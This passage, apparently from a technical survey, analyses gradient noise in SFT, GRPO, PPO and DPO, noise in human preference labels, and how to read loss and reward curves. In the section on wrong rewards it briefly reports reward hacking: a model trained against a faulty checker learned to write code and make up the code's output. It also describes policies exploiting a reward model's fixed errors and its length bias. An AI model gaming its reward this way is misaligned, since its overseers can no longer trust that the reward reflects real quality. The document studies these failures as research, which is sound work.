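| 0.9 | 0.11 | 7.1 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 97 | 92% |

Subtracting the average reward removes all the noise at $p=0.5$, because rewarding the good answer and penalising the bad one then give the same gradient of 0.25. It removes almost none at $p=0.01$, because the average reward is close to zero.

At $p=0.99$ the baseline makes the noise much worse, but only because the model has a single good answer. The gradient of that answer's log-probability is just 0.01, so there was little noise to begin with. A real policy that solves a maths problem 99 percent of the time may do so with thousands of different solutions, each with a large gradient. If the size of the gradient does not depend on whether the answer is correct, the noise is roughly proportional to the average squared weight on the answers. Wen and colleagues show that subtracting the average reward minimises this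 quantity. The subtraction reduces it from 0.99 to 0.0099 at a success rate of 99 percent, but only from 0.01 to 0.0099 at a success rate of 1 percent. Baselines therefore help least when success is rare, which is also when reinforcement learning is slowest compared with SFT.

SFT on a single fixed demonstration has no noise in this model, because the gradient is $1-p$ every time. If 60 percent of demonstrations are the full sentence about Paris and 40 percent are the bare "Paris.", the average push towards the full sentence is $0.6-p$ and the variance is 0.24. For the signal to exceed the noise, it takes one demonstration at $p=0.01$, 24 at $p=0.5$ and 2,400 at $p=0.59$. So SFT updates on mixed demonstrations also become mostly noise near the optimum, but they are very accurate at the start of training, when most of the learning happens.

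### Groups with identical scores

A group of eight gives GRPO no signal if all its scores agree, which happens about 92 percent of the time at $p=0.01$.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive what the remaining groups contribute. With pass/fail rewards and $k$ successes among $G$ answers, the first GRPO update on a prompt is exactly

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big)$$

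where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and the wrong answers. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is largest for an even split.

In the two-answer model at $p=0.01$, this formula gives a noise scale of 12 groups, or 96 answers. Without the division by the standard deviation, the noise scale is 97 answers. GRPO's normalisation therefore enlarges the update but barely changes its ratio of noise to signal.

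Uninformative groups are common. Using solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would have identical scores. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyses the logs of a GRPO run on maths problems with the same group size and finds such groups in 59 percent of 16,882 steps. The share rose from 54 percent early in training to 62 percent late, perhaps because the policy had mastered more of the problems. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of groups with no success and the model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that such groups do harm, because a worse model would fail more often anyway.

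Several remedies exist, and each has a cost:

- **Discarding the groups.** A method called DAPO drops uninformative groups and samples others in their place. The replacements shift training towards prompts of medium difficulty.
- **Larger groups.** Bay and Yearick calculate the group size needed for 95 percent of the average gradient that a very large group would give. It is 11 for a prompt solved half the time and 69 for one solved 5 percent of the time.
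- **A fixed baseline.** *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) describes training with groups of only two answers, 90 percent of them uninformative. Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, gained only 2.9 points over the base model. Giving every success +1 and every failure −1 worked much better. Those weights amount to a constant baseline, so they add no bias, but in a group of failures they only push the sampled answers down.

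### Biases from using the group as its own yardstick

GRPO's group average includes the answer under evaluation. Bay and Yearick show that this only multiplies the advantages by $(G-1)/G$, or 7/8 for groups of eight, and a larger step size can undo the shrinkage. Dividing by the standard deviation does introduce a bias. As the previous section explained, it changes the objective when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another.

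The division also gives rare successes a lot of weight. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, but if seven are correct, each has an advantage of 0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the rare success may be a lucky guess with bad reasoning, which GRPO then strongly reinforces. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that estimating both the average and the standard deviation from the same few answers also adds variance, and proposes a baseline that does not depend on the current group. This baseline may be somewhat out of date, but that adds variance, not bias, because a baseline biases the gradient only if it depends on the answer it is applied to.

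### PPO's value network and clipping

PPO's value network, or critic, can reduce noise in two ways. It adds no bias when it serves only as a baseline. Usually its prediction also replaces part of the actual outcome, which is called bootstrapping. If the critic predicts a score of 0.3 before a token and 0.5 after it, the token gets credit for the 0.2 difference, whatever happens later in the answer. This removes the noise from later tokens but adds the critic's errors.

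A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the actual outcome and the critic's predictions. In an answer of $H$ tokens, the actual outcome has a weight of $\lambda^{H-1}$ in the first token's advantage, and the remaining weight goes to estimates that rely on the critic's later predictions. With the common value of $\lambda=0.95$, the outcome's weight is 7 percent for a 53-token summary and less than one part in a billion for a 500-token answer. At $\lambda=1$ there is no bootstrapping.

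Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tested this trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe an estimator by its noise scale $\nu$ and by $c$, the cosine similarity between its average gradient and the true one. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected cosine similarity to the true gradient is about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

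Suppose an unbiased estimator has $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}032$, and using a critic lowers these to 0.8 and 400. With 64 answers, the update's similarity to the true gradient is 0.30 with the critic and 0.13 without it. Above about 6,000 answers, the unbiased estimator gives the higher similarity, because larger batches reduce noise but not the critic's bias.

In measurements of GRPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the noise scale rose from 144 with episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 with episodes of 200. Spreading a single final reward over more actions makes the gradient noisier, so long answers should have noisier updates than short ones, other things being equal.

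The language model runs used checked answers rather than human preferences and followed the predicted pattern. On maths, the best PPO variant beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 answers per update, while GRPO matched or beat every PPO variant with 1,024 or more. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO's advantage with small batches could be smaller in ordinary RLHF, because the critics in these runs were given reference solutions or grading tests, which most RLHF prompts lack.

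Clipping reduces the noise from reusing answers written by an older policy. An exact correction would multiply the probability ratios of all the tokens in an answer. If each of 200 tokens has become 5 percent more likely, the product is about 17,000, and one answer could dominate the batch. PPO and GRPO instead use a separate, clipped ratio for each token. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *GVPO++*, identify unbounded ratios as a cause of instability in GRPO and clipping as a source of bias. Their method uses no such ratios and instead compares the reward differences within a group of answers with the differences that the current policy implies. They prove that it has the same optimum as RLHF even if the answers come from another policy, as long as that policy can produce every answer the reference model can.

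### Weighting schemes

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compare some 25 rules for weighting successes and failures at a given solve rate. Let a scheme weight successes by $w_S$ and failures by $-w_F$. Log-probability gradients average to zero over all of the policy's answers, so the expected gradient on a prompt is

$$(w_S + w_F)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

If the solve rate $p$ is known exactly, any such scheme just rescales each prompt's gradient, so the bias it adds comes from changing the prompts' relative weights.

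Decugis and colleagues estimate that the noise variance of an unweighted gradient is proportional to $1/(Gp(1-p))$, which makes it about five times as large at a solve rate $p$ of 5 percent as at 50 percent. If all prompts were equally informative, the best weight would be $p(1-p)$, as in GRPO without the division. If the model can learn more from hard prompts, they should get more weight despite the noise. In experiments on programming problems with checked answers, extra weight on hard problems helped a 7-billion-parameter model, while the plain $p(1-p)$ weight worked well for a 32-billion-parameter one. The best weighting also changes during training, as hard prompts become easier.

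They also find that favouring successes makes the policy less varied, and that favouring failures speeds up early learning but concentrates the change to the weights in a single direction. The formula above shows that neither choice changes the average direction of the update on each prompt, so these effects must come from sampling noise, clipping, errors in the estimated solve rate, or differences in the size of the updates.

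### Larger batches and the noise in real runs

A larger batch reduces noise in the gradient without adding bias, but each update needs more answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems with GRPO, using 512 to 32,768 answers per update.

With batches of up to 8,192 answers per update, accuracy depended almost entirely on the total number of answers, provided the step size grew with the square root of the batch size. With batches of 16,384 or more, the model needed 60 percent more answers to reach the same accuracy. When the batch doubled from 1,024 to 2,048 but the step size stayed fixed, the model needed 67 percent more.

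They also recorded the length of the gradient. If noise dominates, the length should shrink in proportion to $B^{-0.5}$, where $B$ is the number of answers in the batch. Between 512 and 8,192 answers it shrank roughly as $B^{-0.47}$. From 16,384 to 32,768 answers it fell to 0.82 times its earlier value, rather than the 0.71 expected from pure noise. If the squared length is the squared signal plus the noise variance divided by $B$, this drop implies a noise scale of about 30,000 answers. With that noise scale, the expected exponent for the smaller batches is −0.46, close to the measured one. The estimate is rough, because the runs used different step sizes and the lengths are medians over part of training, but it suggests that an update based on 1,024 answers contains about five times as much noise as signal.

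Most of this noise probably comes from the sampled answers. Li and colleagues compared 128 prompts with 8 answers each against 64 prompts with 16 answers each, and found gradients of similar length. If most of the noise had come from differences between prompts, halving the number of prompts would have made the gradient about 40 percent longer. However, they sampled more heavily from prompts that the policy solves about half the time, so the prompts may have differed less than usual.

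In their PPO runs, the policy's gradient also shrank with larger batches, but the critic's gradient hardly shrank. Larger batches may therefore help the policy more than they help the critic, which estimates the policy's advantages.

No one appears to have measured gradient variance for both SFT and RLHF on the same language model. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides noise scales from more than 400 training runs, but the language models among them were only pretrained. The well-tuned language model runs ended with noise scales of about 0.5 to 1 million tokens. Even at 1,000 tokens per answer, 30,000 answers would be 30 million tokens, which suggests that reinforcement learning is much noisier per token than imitation, though the models and tasks differ too much for a firmer conclusion. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) compares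 gradients from demonstrations and from the policy's own answers in one model, but it reports only their size, which depends on both signal and noise.

The measurement is feasible. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) froze a document retrieval model, estimated its gradient repeatedly, and found that the usual sampled estimator had 291 to 590 times the variance of the paper's alternative. The same procedure would work for SFT and RLHF on a chat model.

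### Differences between runs

A run can be reliable even if its individual updates are noisy. In Li and colleagues' runs with 1,024 answers per update, the noise is about five times the signal, by a rough estimate. If the signal is 1 unit per update and keeps pointing the same way, it adds up to 120 units over 120 updates. Independent noise grows only with the square root of the number of updates, so it reaches about 59 units. Much of that noise will also fall in directions that barely affect the answers.

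In two studies, repeated GRPO runs gave similar accuracy. *QLPO* (2026) reports results for two models, each trained with three seeds. Average accuracy on five benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.5 points for one model and 0.7 for the other. Answer length varied more, with a standard deviation of about 12 percent. *WinDOM* (2026) reports three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint on a task of locating items on a computer screen. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points, even though the seed also changed which 8,000 prompts the model trained on. Both studies used automatic rewards and only three runs per model.

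SFT results are not always consistent across random seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports accuracy variances over five seeds of 18.2 on RTE and 12.8 on COPA, two language understanding tasks. The corresponding standard deviations are 4.3 and 3.6 points. A low-noise gradient therefore does not guarantee a reproducible result. The figures do not show that SFT varies more than GRPO, because both datasets are small and averages over several benchmarks would vary less. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed in a finetuning run produced variation about twice as large as the error bar usually quoted for a benchmark score.

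Changing only the seed may understate the role of chance in SFT. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning draws new answers on every pass, so features unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out, while SFT has to treat every token of a demonstration as informative. An odd phrase in a demonstration stays the same in every pass and under every seed, so measuring its effect would require training on a new set of demonstrations.

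*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports DPO results from five seeds on a task in which a model describes its own internal activations. The improvement over SFT was much larger than its variation across seeds. This is encouraging, but the task is very different from ordinary preference training.

The most relevant evidence on RLHF is older. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. They ran SFT, reward modelling and PPO with four seeds at each of three model sizes. At 1 billion parameters, two PPO runs moved very far from the SFT model and produced long strings of words without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from these two runs to human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time. The paper describes this problem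 only for the smallest size. The best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80 percent of comparisons.

The failed runs had a higher RLHF reward than the others, so PPO was optimising its objective successfully. The more likely cause is a poor reward model. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of pairs, compared with 73 and 77 percent for the larger ones. The smaller models' accuracy on human comparisons barely differed between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so all four were about equally inaccurate. Only two of the policies exploited the errors so badly, and chance determined which policies did so.

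The spread of scores also varied by about 15 percent between seeds among the 2.8-billion-parameter reward models. Because the KL penalty was fixed at $\beta=0.05$, a wider spread weakens the penalty relative to the reward. Noise from reward modelling can therefore change how far PPO moves the policy, even if the rankings stay the same.

These results only partly support the claim that RLHF is unstable. Huang and colleagues used one untuned step size for every stage and model size, and two failures in four runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 7 to 93 percent. Estimating how often RLHF fails would require many more repeated runs with current models and reward models.

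## Noise in the human data

Larger batches average out sampling variance, but they can't correct a wrong demonstration or a badly judged comparison. A labeller may make a mistake, such as overlooking a false date in a long answer. Two careful labellers may also disagree because one wants a one-line reply and the other wants a page of explanation. More careful work can remove mistakes but not this kind of disagreement, and both appear in the dataset as contradictory choices.

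### What an agreement rate reveals

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, while held-out labellers, who produced none of it, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. The researchers had screened only the training labellers, so screening doesn't seem to have raised agreement.

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each labeller independently gets it wrong at a rate $e$. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

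$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

For an agreement rate of 73 percent, $e$ is about 16 percent. For the held-out labellers it is about 13 percent.

Agreement of 73 percent has other possible explanations, though, and they have different implications for how well any reward model could predict a single labeller's choices:

| Explanation | Agreement | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each labeller makes mistakes on 16% of pairs | 73% | 84% |
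| 84% of labellers have one taste and 16% have the opposite taste | 73% | 84% |
| All labellers agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54% | 73% | 73% |

Showing labellers the same pairs twice would help to separate mistakes from taste. People who make random mistakes on 16 percent of pairs would contradict themselves on 27 percent, while people with fixed tastes never would. Labellers may also make the same mistake, such as choosing a worse answer because it sounds more confident. They would then agree while both being wrong, so the true error rate could be higher than 16 percent.

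InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy. This is well below the best possible accuracy in the first two rows of the table, but close to that in the third. To test the models on unfamiliar people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only to 69.6 percent, so the models had mostly learned preferences that the groups shared. But all the labellers belonged to one team of about 40 contractors with the same instructions, and the wider public may differ from them much more than they differed from each other.

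### Agreement in recent datasets

Recent datasets usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For an evenly balanced choice between two answers, 73 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46. The datasets below use a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so their values are only roughly comparable with this figure.

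*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for agreement between annotators on about 40,000 comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found only 0.268 for the MultiPref dataset and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series. Filtering probably accounts for much of the gap. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so such a filter could produce perfect agreement from pure noise. The effect is weaker on the six-level scale they used, but 0.890 still overstates how much the annotators agreed before filtering.

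The argument for filtering out outliers is that they are often mistakes. *HelpSteer3* (2025), which describes a related dataset of written feedback, bases this conclusion on an informal inspection of cases such as one annotator rating an answer slightly helpful when four others rated it perfectly helpful.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about pairs on which annotators were divided, which made up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. They cited length in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear prompts in 20 and 22 percent. They cited errors in the answers, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently, in only 14 and 24 percent. The researchers inferred these causes without asking the annotators, and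 agreed only moderately with each other about them. They also left out pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences, where careless choices may be more common. Still, it seems clear that much of the disagreement is about taste.

Reward models don't reflect disagreement between annotators well. One model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, and 1.34 when they had strong but opposite preferences. Reinforcement learning would therefore push the policy almost as hard on divisive pairs as on clear ones.

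### How the noise passes through each method

SFT copies errors in proportion to how often they occur, as with the demonstrations that named Lyon as France's capital. If a developer always takes the model's most likely answer, scattered errors may never appear, but an error that most demonstrators make will still show up.

In preference training, random mistakes have a different effect. If people truly prefer an answer with probability $q$ and a share $e$ of the labels is flipped at random, the observed preference is

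$$\tilde q = (1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\big(q - \tfrac12\big)$$

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this relationship for both reward models and DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds of the preference, so we can calculate how much the gap shrinks. The table uses the 16 percent error rate from above.

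| True preference | True gap | Observed preference | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.27 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 70% | 0.87 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 81% | 1.42 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 84% | 1.65 |

As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, $1-2e$ is positive and the order of the answers stays the same. But large gaps shrink more than small ones, and no learned gap can exceed 1.66. The reward model therefore distinguishes poorly between a modest flaw and a terrible one. The RLHF optimum depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so halving a gap has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty for that pair, and the policy stays closer to the reference model.

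This calculation assumes unlimited comparisons. With limited data, a reward model also learns some of the labellers' random mistakes. It then gives the same answer the same wrong score every time, and a policy can learn to exploit these fixed errors.

DPO has a similar problem, because its update is larger for pairs that the policy ranks against the label. For the pair with a 95 percent true preference, 81 percent of the noisy labels favor one response and 19 percent favor the other. At the noisy optimum, the majority labels have a weight of 0.19 and the minority labels have a weight of 0.81, so their updates cancel. But each pair usually has only one label, and if that label is wrong, no correct label for the same pair offsets its update.

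A systematic bias does not average out. Suppose raters add 0.5 to the score of the longer answer. They will choose the longer of two equally good answers 62 percent of the time, and collecting more comparisons will only make the estimate of that rate more precise. If the reference model writes long and short answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or 148, so the policy writes long answers 99.3 percent of the time. SFT on demonstrations that are 62 percent long answers would keep the share at 62 percent.

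Optimisation amplifies any consistent difference in reward, so even if 62 percent of people really do prefer long answers, the 38 percent who prefer short answers would almost never get one. If the preference is a mistake, continued training can also lower true quality while the reward rises.

### Experiments with wrong demonstrations

In SFT, incorrect answers can do more damage than the proportional rule suggests. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that finetuning GPT-4o on data with just 10 percent incorrect answers caused a sharp drop in both technical performance and safety. The proportional rule describes the answers to a single prompt, but a model may also generalise from wrong answers on some prompts to answering badly on others. Finetuning itself may have caused part of the drop, since the comparison was with GPT-4o before finetuning, which was nearly perfect on these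 tasks. However, harmful answers became more common as the share of incorrect data grew, which suggests the errors were also a cause.

Noise in the prompts may even help. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) garbled 25 to 100 percent of the instructions in instruction tuning data and suggests that this can make models more robust to badly worded requests. Prompt masking would keep the garbled text itself out of the loss.

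### Experiments with flipped and close comparisons

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset, after flipping 0, 20 or 40 percent of the labels. They used each reward model to pick the best of 20 answers from the SFT model, then had GPT-5 compare the picked answers with the SFT model's default answers. For DPO, GPT-5 judged the trained policy's own answers. The table shows win rates averaged over the four combinations of model and dataset.

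| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, standard loss | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Reward model, corrected loss | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO, standard loss | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| DPO, corrected loss | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

The formula implies that flipping 40 percent of the labels leaves every preference only a fifth as far from an even split. The standard methods still beat the SFT model on average, which fits the prediction that random flips weaken the signal without reversing it. DPO lost slightly more than the reward models, but choosing among 20 answers is much milder optimisation than reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't show that RLHF is more robust than DPO.

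The corrected loss gives little weight to pairs that the model strongly ranks against the label, on the assumption that those labels are probably wrong. It improved DPO by almost 10 points even when no labels were deliberately flipped. The original labels may contain many errors, or the loss may help for some other reason. Its derivation assumes that every pair has a right answer, so it would also treat a minority's real preferences as errors.

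In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) use the policy's own ranking to estimate whether each label is right, flipped or a tie, and then reinforce, reverse or mute the update. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 5 to 30 percent of labels flipped. At 30 percent, it won 62 percent of comparisons with a DPO model trained on unflipped data, while four of the five other noise-resistant methods won between 27 and 39 percent. The test set has only 80 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. In a separate experiment that replaced up to 30 percent of the pairs with exact ties, the method's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points, so pairs without a better answer also seem to harm training.

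Ranking accuracy can hide the effect of noise. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports that added label noise lowered the win rates of two DPO variants but hardly changed their accuracy on test comparisons. This is roughly what the formula predicts, because random flips shrink the gaps between answers without changing their order.

Preference labels for pairs of similar quality are noisy even if no one makes a mistake. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will choose the worse answer 45 percent of the time when the reward gap is 0.2. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two answers' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Results got worse as the difference shrank. But after DPO on the clearer pairs, SFT on the preferred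 answers from the closest 7,387 pairs improved the model further.

A likely reason is that SFT only needs the preferred answer to be good, whereas DPO needs it to be better than the other one. If both answers are good, choosing the wrong one does SFT little harm. Language models rated the answers in this dataset, so the study is only indirect evidence about close human judgments.

### Experiments with wrong rewards

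Researchers have studied noisy rewards mostly in RLVR, where they can compare a faulty checker with a correct one. If the checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones at random, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If both rates equal $e$, then $J$ is $1-2e$, the same factor as for flipped comparisons. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that GRPO improves the model more slowly as $J$ falls, stops improving it when $J$ is zero, and makes it worse when $J$ is negative. The paper's experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems followed this pattern.

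In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40 percent of questions flipped, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent flipped, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

Accepting wrong answers also tends to do more harm than rejecting correct ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks and three seeds. Accuracy was 48.4 percent with a clean checker, 47.8 percent when the checker rejected 10 percent of correct answers, and 46.8 percent when it accepted 10 percent of wrong ones. $J$ is 0.9 in both noisy cases, but GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which false acceptances increase on hard problems. For a problem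 the policy solves 5 percent of the time, the formula for very large groups predicts that false rejections weaken the push by 5 percent and false acceptances weaken it by 44 percent.

Systematic errors can be much worse than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic problems with deliberately faulty checkers. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and reached almost the same accuracy as with a correct checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, because the model learned to write code and make up the code's output.

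A policy can learn to exploit a consistent preference in the labels, such as one for long answers, by producing a word or style that reliably earns a reward, but it can't learn to exploit random flips. A reward model's errors are also fixed once it is trained, so experiments that draw new random flips each time probably underestimate the harm that label noise does in RLHF.

Errors in reference answers also stay the same throughout training, because the policy is scored against the same wrong answer on every pass. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct maths answers with wrong ones that a model had generated. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percent when 10 percent of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 percent when all of them were. They also found that 16.4 percent of the "wrong" answers in an earlier dataset were correct,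 which had made RLVR look more tolerant of errors than it is.

They then tested the effect of real human mistakes, using 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They found and corrected errors in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12 percent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

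## What the loss and reward curves reveal

A single update is too noisy to show whether training is still helping, so developers follow curves, mainly of the loss and the reward, to decide when to stop. The same rise or fall can mean different things depending on the method.

### Validation loss and human ratings in SFT

A model can reach a low training loss by memorising its demonstrations, so developers also compute the loss on held-out demonstrations, called the validation loss. If the validation loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting, and the usual advice is to stop training. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's SFT models began to overfit after one pass over the data. They trained for 16 passes anyway, because the extra passes raised both the reward model's scores and the human ratings. They chose the final SFT model by its reward model score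 on held-out prompts, a score that predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

Validation loss can be higher for a policy that gives better answers. Suppose that 55 percent of held-out demonstrations name France's capital in a full sentence, 40 percent consist of "Paris." and 5 percent of "Lyon". A policy with these probabilities has the lowest possible validation loss, 0.85. A more confident policy, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, has a loss of 1.25, but it is wrong 1 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Raters judge the answers a policy writes, so they would prefer the second policy. Its loss is higher mainly because it gives too little probability to "Paris.", which is also a good answer. Growing confidence may explain the InstructGPT result too, though Ouyang and colleagues did not test this.

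More passes over the demonstrations do not always make a model a better starting point for reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from models trained for only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. After 16 passes, a model would probably write less varied answers, so reinforcement learning would have fewer differences in reward to learn from.

In instruction tuning on the large FLAN collection, by contrast, the reward model's score levelled off after about 400,000 examples. GPT-3 saw each example only once, so repetition cannot explain the plateau. The shrinking step size probably can't either, since it was still about 70 percent of its peak at that point if the schedule covered a million examples. More likely, GPT-3 had little left to learn from FLAN's tasks about the open-ended requests on which the reward model scored its answers. Ouyang and colleagues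 concluded that longer training was unlikely to improve human ratings, and kept the checkpoint with the highest score, at 896,000 examples. Such a plateau marks the limit of a dataset on one measure, and a different dataset can still do better, as the 13,000-prompt demonstration set did.

### Why reward models usually get one pass

Validation loss is a better guide for reward models because it measures how well they compare answers, which is their job. In the InstructGPT project, validation loss clearly worsened when the reward model trained for more than one pass over the data, while changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent made little difference.

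A reward model can overfit in a single pass if the data repeats the same answers. In a ranking of nine answers, each one appears in eight pairs. Ouyang and colleagues saw this overfitting when they shuffled all the pairs together, and solved it by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update.

Training a reward model repeatedly on the same comparisons also seems to add very little. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared repeated passes with fresh data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 that comes from guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Single-pass training was still in use in 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* described a helpfulness reward model trained for one pass over 66,000 pairs judged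 by another language model.

### PPO's loss and the curves practitioners watch

PPO's policy loss gives almost no information about progress. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO as a cycle of sampling answers and updating on them. At the start of each cycle, the ratio $\rho$ is 1 for every token, so the objective equals the average advantage in the batch. In GRPO this average is zero if every answer counts equally, and PPO implementations usually rescale the advantages so that their average is also zero.

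A GRPO group with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 has the same advantages, and therefore the same loss, as a group from a much better policy with scores of 12, 11, 11 and 10. The gradient isn't zero in either case, because raising the probability of the best answer and lowering that of the worst would improve the objective. The updates improve it a little, but scores in the next batch are compared with their own group's average. A loss curve that hovers around zero can therefore occur with fast progress, no progress or decline.

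In RLHF, practitioners watch the reward, the KL divergence from the reference model, the entropy and the answer length. The reward curve shows whether the policy is getting better at what the reward model measures, and KL shows how far the policy has moved from the reference model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates when there was no KL penalty, and levelled off when the penalty was strong. If entropy approaches zero, the policy is writing nearly the same answer every time, which leaves little signal to learn from.

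Answer length is harder to interpret. In the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used checked answers, answers grew steadily longer while accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. In RLHF, growing length may only mean that the policy is exploiting a bias towards long answers in the reward. Counting how often an answer states its conclusion can be more informative. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examines a reinforcement learning run on checkable problems in which held-out accuracy peaked and then fell. The average count rose from 1.8 to 68. Across checkpoints, the count's correlation with held-out accuracy was −0.87, compared with −0.51 for length.

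### What a falling DPO loss can hide

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, suppose the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 10 and the rejected answer's by 30. The loss is 0.13, far below its starting value of 0.69, although the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times less likely. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 10 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 10. Developers therefore need to plot the two log-probabilities separately, especially since the squeezing effect can push both down.

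A fall in the chosen answer's probability is not necessarily bad, though. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the reference model has usually had SFT on the chosen answers. If it matches their distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(y_c)\big] \approx -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

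KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls whenever the policy moves away from the reference model, in any direction. In experiments, win rates first rose as this average fell, then declined.

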